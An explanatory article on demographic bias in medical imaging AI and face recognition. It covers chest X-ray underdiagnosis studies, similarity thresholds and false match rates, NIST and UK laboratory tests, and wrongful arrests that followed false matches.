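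This is sound statistics if the disease really is three times as common in group A among the patients the network will see. The scores are then calibrated: about 63% of patients who score 63% have the disease, as do about 31% of those who score 31%. Ignoring the difference would make the scores less accurate for both groups. Even so, a sick person in group B is more likely to go without treatment, and a hospital may reasonably decide that a 31% risk justifies another test.

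The calculation is wrong if the 10% reflects missed diagnoses. Suppose the disease affects 30% of both groups, but doctors recorded only a third of the cases in group B, regardless of what the X-rays looked like. The correct probability for both patients is then 63%, and the network underestimates it by half for the patient from group B. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the error, because the test labels come from the same records. If the doctors and the network both missed a person's illness, the test would count the network's prediction as correct.

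Figures that are right for one hospital can also be wrong for another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that race may affect disease indirectly, through factors such as socioeconomic status, and that this effect can vary between places and over time. They contrast this with sex, which is a direct causal factor in breast cancer. They argue that the people who deploy a model should decide whether it may use race as a stand-in for such factors.

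### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

The pattern in the worked example also appears in real data. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three large public collections of chest X-rays and on a combined set of 707,626 images. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with signs of disease whom the network wrongly labelled "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. If a hospital used such a network to decide whom to see first, these patients would wait longer.

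Only one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, recorded race. In that collection, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients. It was also higher for women, patients under 20 and people with Medicaid, US public insurance for those on low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women.

The groups with more missed diagnoses generally had fewer false alarms. The network erred towards "healthy" for these patients, as it would if it had learned that they were less likely to be ill. If their X-rays had been harder to interpret, both kinds of error should have been more common.

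The choice of measure also affects which group appears worse off. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated how many of the patients labelled "no finding" were ill. By this measure, women did better than men and younger patients did better than older ones. Few young patients were ill, so few of those the network cleared were ill, even though it missed a large share of the young patients who were.

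Past underdiagnosis may explain part of the racial gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors already underdiagnose some diseases, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in Black patients. The study's labels came from clinical records, so they may contain the same bias. If so, the true gap could be larger than the measured one, for the reason given in the worked example.

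Newer models have similar gaps. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model that combines images and text, also using MIMIC-CXR. The underdiagnosis rate differed between racial groups. It also differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed diagnoses again had fewer false alarms.

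### Do models that encode race more strongly have larger gaps?

A network may contain information about race without using it to make a diagnosis. To look for a connection, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR. They varied the training methods and settings, and which of four labels each network predicted: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or "no finding".

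To measure how strongly a network encoded race, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict race from the list of numbers that the network computes from an X-ray before making a diagnosis. They did the same for age, sex, and the combination of sex and race. They then compared the strength of the encoding with the gap in missed diagnoses between groups, such as Black and white patients.

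Networks that encoded more demographic information generally had larger gaps. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between how strongly a network encoded race and the size of its racial gap was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For "no finding", the corresponding correlation was 0.81 for sex and race combined and 0.82 for age. The largest gaps were between age groups, at up to 30 percentage points.

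These correlations are good evidence, but not proof, that networks use demographic shortcuts. A training setting could make a network encode race more strongly and also widen the gap for some other reason. Yang and colleagues also tested the networks on a set of patients in which every group had the same disease rate. Some gaps shrank, including the racial gap for "no finding", but significant gaps remained. Differences in disease rates between groups in the test data therefore explain only part of the gaps.

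### Do corrected models stay fair at new hospitals?

Yang and colleagues also tried several training methods that aim to remove shortcuts. One gives more weight to the group the network does worst on. Another penalises the network if a second network can predict a patient's group from the first network's internal numbers. On new patients from the same source, the best of these methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy.

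The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. The networks that were most accurate on the original data also tended to be most accurate elsewhere, but fairness often did not carry over. For fluid around the lungs, the networks with the smallest gaps between age groups on the original data also had the smallest gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with groups defined by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairest at first tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic, five had negative correlations and three had only weak positive ones.

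The evidence on race is narrower, because only one of the five outside collections, CheXpert from Stanford, recorded it. The racial results therefore cover only a move from one US hospital system to another. About 5% of CheXpert's images were of Black patients.

A simple formula shows why a gap can reappear. If a group's error rate rises by a certain amount at a new hospital, then

new gap = old gap + rise for group 1 − rise for group 2

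A network with equal error rates for two groups at one hospital will have unequal rates at another unless the move changes both rates by the same amount. In one test, Yang and colleagues applied a network trained on the Stanford images to the Boston images. At Stanford, it wrongly labelled sick women and sick men "no finding" at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

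Developers usually have to choose a network before they have data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing across 42 combinations of collection, diagnosis and characteristic. On average, the networks that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps at new hospitals than those with the smallest gaps on the original data. This supports the idea that demographic shortcuts cause some of the unfairness. A network can have equal error rates at one hospital because its shortcuts happen to balance out there, but they may not balance out elsewhere.

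Equal error rates can conflict with good calibration. For "no finding", networks with smaller racial gaps in missed diagnoses tended to have larger racial gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.64. In the worked example, the network can miss the same share of sick people in both groups only if it raises the scores in group B above the true probabilities or uses a lower cut-off for that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several problems with separate cut-offs, including the difficulty of setting one accurately for a small group and the unclear boundaries of racial categories.

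### Other causes of racial gaps

Unequal errors can also arise because the training data include too few members of a group. This can't be the whole explanation for the X-ray results, since women made up 48% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and still had a higher underdiagnosis rate than men. Gichoya and colleagues also cite earlier work that found racial disparities were not simply due to under-representation in the training data. But some gaps shrank when Yang and colleagues rebalanced the training data, so the number of examples probably matters in some cases.

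Labels can be biased even when doctors make the right diagnosis. Researchers can't label the large X-ray collections by hand, so they use software to extract labels from radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether this software is equally accurate for all groups of patients. Better labels can help. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) describes networks that learned to predict patients' pain from knee X-rays, and presents this as a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain.

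Cameras and lighting matter more for photographs than for X-rays. Dark skin reflects less light, so a camera may record less detail in a dim room, and a network trained mostly on light skin may do worse on dark skin even in well-lit pictures. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review, notes that skin tone affects networks that analyse skin images. An X-ray doesn't record skin colour, and differences in equipment probably don't explain how networks detect race from X-rays, because networks could still detect it when all the images came from the same equipment. But differences between scanners could contribute to unequal diagnoses if racial groups attend different hospitals.

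These causes can occur together, and a single accuracy figure for each group can't separate them. Researchers can partly separate them by changing one factor at a time, as in the ink experiment, or by equalising disease rates in the test data. But according to the 2026 review, most studies of diagnostic models that combine several kinds of data report only overall performance, so they would not reveal a gap between groups.

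## Why does face recognition make more errors on some groups?

Most face recognition systems apply one similarity threshold to everyone, but two strangers tend to get higher similarity scores in some groups than in others, so more pairs from those groups pass the threshold by mistake. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, NIST, 2019) found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Some algorithms now have much smaller gaps, but one that British police use still had large gaps in a 2025 test.

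### From a face to a similarity score

A face matcher aligns each face to a standard position, then uses a neural network to convert it into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on pictures of people whose identities they know, so that pictures of the same person get similar templates and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. The trained network contains no list of known people, and it usually processes faces that were not in its training data.

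Software then compares two templates by calculating a similarity score. One common method scales each template to a length of 1, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. If templates had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) would score 0.6. With a face-match threshold of 0.8, the system would report the first pair as a possible match and reject the second.

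Each developer scores similarity on its own scale, so a threshold of 0.8 may be strict in one product and lax in another. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) adds that a similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person.

### Why one threshold gives unequal errors

Suppose the scores of different people follow a bell curve that averages 0.5 in group A and 0.6 in group B, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.1 in both. A threshold of 0.8 is three standard deviations above the average in group A but only two above it in group B. The share of pairs that the system wrongly matches is the part of each curve above the threshold:

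group A: 0.13%

group B: 2.3%

People in group B are about 17 times as likely to be falsely matched with a stranger from their own group, even though the two curves largely overlap.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false match rates to 0.003% and 0.13%, but the ratio between them grows from 17 to about 43, because a bell curve thins out proportionally faster farther from its average. The system also misses more true matches. If two pictures of the same person score 0.95 on average, with a spread of 0.05, it misses 0.13% of true matches at a threshold of 0.8 and 16% at 0.9.

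Separate thresholds of 0.8 for group A and 0.9 for group B would give both groups the same false match rate. But NIST notes that a system usually cannot adjust its threshold to whoever is in the photograph, and the higher threshold would cause far more missed matches in group B. Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for ignoring this. Those studies compare missed matches at a fixed false positive rate instead of at the single threshold a real system would use, which hides the differences in false positives between groups.

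### How a large database multiplies small errors

A search compares one picture with everyone in a database, so even a very rare error has many chances to occur. If the false match rate for a single comparison is FMR, the database holds N people and the comparisons are independent, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

When the result is small, it is close to N × FMR. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. The system wrongly flags about one visitor in 2,000, or five a day if 10,000 people visit. With 180,000 people on the list, the system would wrongly flag about one visitor in six at the same false match rate.

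Differences between groups grow in the same way. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men, and women never match men. The approximate formula gives an FPIR of 20% for women and 0.8% for men. Searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database would produce about 200 false positives for women and 8 for men, although women make up a fifth of the database.

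Not every algorithm follows this formula. Some developers adjust the scores in a search according to the other scores in that search, and some use an index that avoids comparing every pair. With some of these algorithms, FPIR stays roughly constant as the database grows. Adjusting the scores may also help make FPIR more equal across groups, because it can lower all the scores of a face that gets unusually high scores against many strangers.

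### What Gender Shades tested

Much of the public debate about these errors began with *Gender Shades* (2018), which studied a different task, classifying faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The three products misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

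IBM and Microsoft replied that they were improving their software. In a retest published in 2019, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17% for IBM, 4% for Megvii and 1.5% for Microsoft. It was 31% for Amazon, which the first study had not tested. Amazon objected that classifying gender is not the same as identifying a person.

Amazon was right that face recognition differs from gender classification, since a face matcher compares templates instead of choosing a label. Grother and colleagues point out that people widely cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, though neither had tested it. But the retest suggests that companies can shrink such a gap quickly once someone has measured it.

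### NIST's 2019 report

Grother and colleagues tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million US government photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and images from visa and immigration applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race, so for the others the researchers used country of birth instead, choosing 24 countries with little recent long-distance immigration.

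False positives varied far more between groups than false negatives, which usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In the US mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people. In one-to-one comparisons, women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and the rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

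Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Some search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives between groups, including one from the French company Idemia and one from the Japanese company NEC that was among the most accurate in the test. So even in 2019, an algorithm could be highly accurate without a large gap.

### How far have the best algorithms closed the gap?

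NIST now publishes search results for eight groups: men and women from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. Each algorithm searches for people in a database of about 350,000 travellers, using good-quality application photographs. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that searches for East European women who are not in the database return a false match 0.2% of the time.

In examples NIST highlighted in December 2025, one algorithm's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so the highest rate would be at most about 0.6%. The choice of product can therefore matter more than general progress in the technology.

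Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the database contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. Dividing by 3.4 still leaves a roughly 60-fold difference per person in the database, so most of the gap must come from the algorithm.

NIST concludes that the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still distribute errors unevenly, though demographic differences have little effect on some of them. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported in August that NIST's newest search results ranked IDEMIA's algorithm first in most scenarios and in the top tier for fairness in false positives. A buyer could therefore get both high accuracy and a small gap between groups, but this doesn't help people whose police force or shop still uses an older algorithm or one with less even errors.

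### The UK police database algorithm

For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested one algorithm, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. British police use it for retrospective facial recognition in the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white).

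With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. The problem was false matches in the 3,914 searches for people who were not in it. The table shows how often these occurred, alongside the overall TPIR.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
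| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is very uncertain because the white rate, 0.04%, has an equally large standard error, but the difference is statistically significant. The ratio was still about 10 at 0.75, where false matches were common enough to measure more reliably. At 0.80, the FPIR was much higher for Black women than for Black men, whose rate was only 0.4%, so a single figure for Black people would hide this difference.

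A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, which had been unequal across ethnic groups at another setting, but the system still missed some groups more often than others. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. It was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%.

The test has two main limits. The 60 Black women and 51 Black men each appeared in many searches, so a few people with easily confused faces could shift the results. The photographs were also generally sharp and well posed. Crime-scene images may be neither, and the laboratory notes that poorer images may need a different threshold.

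### Who is harmed by a false match?

As National Physical Laboratory researchers explain, a false match in a retrospective search affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect. It doesn't directly affect the unknown person in the picture. But most of the candidates a search returns belong to the same group as that person, so searches for unknown Black women will mostly put other Black women at risk.

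The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database and recorded who was returned as the top candidate. With equal numbers of searches for each group and no threshold, Black women made up 20% of these candidates and white men 13%. At a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 37% and 4%. The threshold still reduced wrong matches to both groups, because only 34% of searches then returned anyone. Per 100 searches, the number of Black women wrongly returned as the top candidate fell from 20 to about 13, and the number of white men from 13 to about 1.

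The results also depend on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated them as if each group's share of searches matched its share of arrests in England and Wales, keeping the threshold at 0.70. The table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of the wrong top candidates.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
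| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

More white men would be wrongly named than members of any other group, because police would search for white men most often. The laboratory concludes that how often police search for each group can have more effect on who is wrongly named than the algorithm's bias. But relative to the number of searches for their group, Black women would be wrongly named about 20 times as often as white men.

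When police compare live video with a watchlist, a false match can also harm the passer-by, because an officer may stop them. How often the software errs is a separate question from how people act on a match and how some matches have led to wrongful arrests.

### Tests of other police algorithms

The National Physical Laboratory tested live recognition software with the same volunteers, who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff almost 4,000 times in 2022. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives these false positive rates for a watchlist of 180,000 images. Corsight's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's.

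| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
| 45 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 5.02% |

The differences were statistically significant at settings of 50 and below but not at 55, which police have used in some deployments. The laboratory therefore considers the algorithm equitable at 55. The lack of a significant difference there is weak evidence of equal treatment, because only three volunteers caused all seven false alerts, and a test of 401 people can miss a real difference when errors are this rare.

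The laboratory also considers operational use, where watchlists are much smaller than 180,000 images. A list a tenth as long should produce about a tenth as many false alerts. With 1,800 images and a threshold of 50, the expected false-alert rate for Black women is about 0.03%, well below the 0.1% limit that UK police guidance suggests for most operations. The laboratory counts this as equitable too, although the relative gap between groups is as large as before.

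The laboratory found a similar result in an earlier test of NEC's NeoFace software. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reports no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.60, but more false positives for Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. At 0.60, the expected rate was one false match per 6,000 people scanned with a watchlist of 10,000. Madeleine Stone of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called that "nothing to boast about" when police scan tens of thousands of people a day. At that rate, scanning 30,000 people would produce about five false alerts.

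All three algorithms had larger gaps in false positives between groups at lower thresholds, and Black people were among the groups with the most false positives for each algorithm. The misses were less consistent across algorithms. Cognitec's software missed Black men most often, while Corsight's recognised them most often, at 94% compared with 86% for white men. That difference was not statistically significant. Both algorithms were tested on the same volunteers, so the volunteers' faces alone can't explain the opposite results.

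### What causes the differences?

Training data are a likely cause of unequal false positives. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that an algorithm can give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group if its training images included too few people from that group. The network then has less chance to learn which features distinguish them. The Chinese algorithms fit this explanation because their developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on. In 2022 NIST also noted that some Chinese algorithms made more false matches among Europeans. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, the pattern should not depend on where the developer is based.

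This evidence is indirect. Grother and colleagues tested finished algorithms without access to their training data, and they did not try to explain the causes of their results. More varied training data may not be enough, because developers also choose what to optimise. According to Grother and colleagues, developers who entered NIST's tests had mainly tried to reduce missed matches overall, which gave them little reason to equalise false positives across groups.

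Poor photography better explains missed matches (false negatives). Underexposing dark skin or overexposing light skin can make two photographs of the same person look less alike. In the 2019 mugshots, which police take with standard lighting and equipment, Black people had the lowest rates of missed matches. In the hurried border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. This suggests that better photography can reduce this inequality, although differences in the time between photographs may also have affected the mugshot results.

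The gap in false positives appears even in high-quality portraits, so better photographs would not remove it. Bad images can also add false positives. Grother shows that comparing very low-resolution faces can produce high similarity scores for different people.

Race, age and sex all affect error rates, and their effects can combine. With one algorithm from 2023, Grother found a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. In the Cognitec test, people aged 42 to 76 had the lowest false positive rate, at 0.1% compared with 2.2% to 5.2% in the younger groups. This doesn't necessarily contradict NIST's findings about the elderly, because the oldest group in the Cognitec test included many middle-aged people.

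A group can also expect more false positives if more of its members are in the database or if operators search for its members more often, according to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022). Police searches could therefore produce more false matches for some groups even if the algorithm were equally accurate for all of them.

But an unbalanced database can't explain the Cognitec results, because the laboratory included equal numbers of people from each group. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) describes a similar control by NIST, which ran searches in a database of 800,000 Black and 800,000 white men, all aged 21 to 40. Grother and colleagues concluded that the gaps in one-to-one comparisons usually persisted in searches. The police algorithm's unequal false positives therefore most likely come from the way its developer trained it. Any over-representation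 of Black people in a real police database would add to the effect.

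## What happens when people act on a false match or alarm?

A false match harms someone when people act on it, for example when a detective arrests the person whose photograph the software returned, or a shop worker orders a customer to leave. Police forces usually require someone to check the result first, but the reviewer may make the same mistake as the software, or treat the match as proof when it is only a lead.

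### The threshold that British police raised and then lowered

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned of the bias in their national face search from a National Physical Laboratory review for the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. Citing internal police documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher face-match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after police forces complained.

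The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that false matches also waste police time.

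The two percentages don't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match can be wrong. In the laboratory's published test, a threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives and lost relatively few true matches. But crime-scene images may be much poorer than the test photographs, so a strict threshold could lose many more true matches in practice. To measure this loss, police would need to record which leads turned out to be right. Computer Weekly reported that a Scottish review found no data on outcomes or false positives.

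The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold was in use in December 2025. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of over 99% at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups were large.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

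### How often is a match wrong?

Even with a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 99%, how far an officer can trust a match also depends on how often the people police search for are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, with that TPIR and the laboratory's false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 9.9% for that group.

| Suspects who are in the database | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
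|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 891 | 10 | 1% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 495 | 50 | 9% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 99 | 89 | 47% |

With the laboratory's FPIR of 0.04% for white people, the share would stay below 1% in all three cases. An officer who has found that matches for white suspects are nearly always right could therefore trust matches for Black women too much.

### What the police inspectorate found

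The Home Office says a match is intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator first compares the faces. An investigating officer then reviews the match and must look for other evidence before acting on it. The Home Office said these safeguards protected the public from the algorithm's bias, but it also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces were using the system.

The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, quotes its conclusion that some officers placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough checks. The inspectors also found that police did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. Some forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes more people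 to false matches.

Police carried out 291,341 retrospective facial recognition searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for someone to check. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the available databases before closing an investigation.

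The ICO's audits of five police forces also suggest that retrospective searches have weaker safeguards than live cameras. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance with data protection law was lower for retrospective searches.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

As of November 2025, police forces had not reported any wrongful arrests after searches of the national database. The first publicly known case came two months later. Thames Valley Police ran a search using video footage of a suspect in a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, and the software matched the suspect with Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who lived in Southampton and had never been to Milton Keynes.

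An officer then compared the faces, and Thames Valley Police said this visual assessment also contributed to the decision to arrest Choudhury (People of Color in Tech, 2026). On 8 January 2026, police came to the home he shared with his parents, handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours, releasing him at 2 a.m. Choudhury and the man in the footage were both of South Asian heritage, but Choudhury told Liberty Investigates that the man was noticeably younger and that the only resemblance was their curly hair (*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*).

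Choudhury is seeking damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to his barristers in Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. His solicitor, Gould (2026), recalls in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the association of elected police commissioners had earlier said the lack of any known harm from the biased algorithm was "more by luck than design".

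The case shows that a person checking a false match can wrongly confirm it. One case can't show that bias in the algorithm caused the mistake, since software with equal error rates across racial groups would also sometimes confuse two South Asian men.

### Why human reviewers miss false matches

Face search makes the reviewer's job unusually hard. The software picks the most similar faces from about 19 million custody photographs, so even when all the candidates are wrong, they may look a lot like the suspect. A reviewer who would easily tell two random strangers apart may fail to tell the suspect from one of these candidates.

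In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on a system that screened passport applications for fraud. Participants looked through lists of candidates chosen by the software and decided whether the applicant was among them. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Experience alone was evidently not enough to improve accuracy, though training and selection may help. The errors included both missing the right person and choosing the wrong one, so the study doesn't give a rate of false accusations.

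Asking a witness to confirm the match can also give false reassurance. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for the theft of watches from a shop in 2018. Investigators had run a still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. They showed this photograph, in a line-up of six, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked out Williams. Police then obtained a warrant, arrested him outside his home and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

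The line-up added little evidence beyond the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the line-up with the same video was likely to select him too. In 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Williams and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up.

An alibi may not help someone who has been falsely matched. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, a facial recognition match was the key evidence police used against this alibi. Dillon was later cleared and joined a lawsuit against the police in June 2026.

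### What US arrest counts can show

In June 2026, CBS News reported more than a dozen US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition. The Federation of American Scientists had earlier counted at least nine. Most of the early cases involved Black people. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, listed seven confirmed misidentifications by early 2024, six of them of Black people.

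The seventh was Harvey Murphy, a white man whom police arrested for an armed robbery at a sunglasses shop in Houston. Murphy was in California when the robbery happened, and prosecutors dropped the charges. In a lawsuit, he blamed his arrest on a face search by the companies that ran the shop, and said that other inmates had sexually assaulted him in jail.

These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests followed a face search. Twelve wrongful arrests would be 1.2% of 1,000 arrests but 0.012% of 100,000. The number of wrongful arrests is uncertain too, since some defendants never learn that police used face recognition and others may plead guilty to avoid a trial.

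The racial pattern is also hard to interpret without knowing whom police searched for. If 80% of the searches had been for Black suspects, software with equal error rates for all races would have produced about 80% of its false matches among Black people, which is close to six in seven. The laboratory tests are better evidence that some algorithms make more false matches for Black people. The arrests show how much harm a single false match can do, whatever the person's race. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false match, and her lawsuit alleges that North Dakota police had no other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

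### The Kentucky ruling

Courts have begun to consider whether a match is enough to justify an arrest. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and he spent time in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. Osorio then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

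On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right.

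The detective had obtained a warrant, so a judge or magistrate could also have stopped the arrest. But a court can't assess a match unless the police say how they found the suspect, and Meredith saw "good reason" to think that the court would have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling is not a final judgment. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Osorio still has to prove his case. Osorio alleges in his complaint that the police department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. If so, the policy did not prevent the arrest, and the threat of personal liability might give officers a stronger reason to follow it.

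### False alarms in shops and schools

Private companies have acted on false matches with even fewer safeguards. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of US shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers around shops, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

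The FTC blamed Rite Aid for putting many poor-quality pictures in its database, not testing the system's accuracy before using it, and not properly training its staff. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single picture in more than 130 shops across the country, and one person could not have visited them all in that time. The FTC also said that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order banning it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

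In October 2025, Omnilert software that looks for guns in security camera footage flagged a 16-year-old student holding an empty crisp packet at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's reviewers passed the image to the school district's security team, who found no weapon and cancelled the alert. The head teacher, who did not know it had been cancelled, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived, pointed guns at the student and handcuffed him before they found the packet.

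The district's reviewers had corrected the software's mistake, but the correction did not reach the people acting on the alert. Better image recognition might have prevented the alarm, but once it had gone out, the student's safety depended on how quickly the staff shared what they knew. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended, because its purpose was to get images to people for rapid checking.

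### The police case for face recognition

British police have made thousands of arrests with the help of facial recognition. In 2024–25, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10, or about one in 200, were false. The alerts led to 962 arrests, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 more arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

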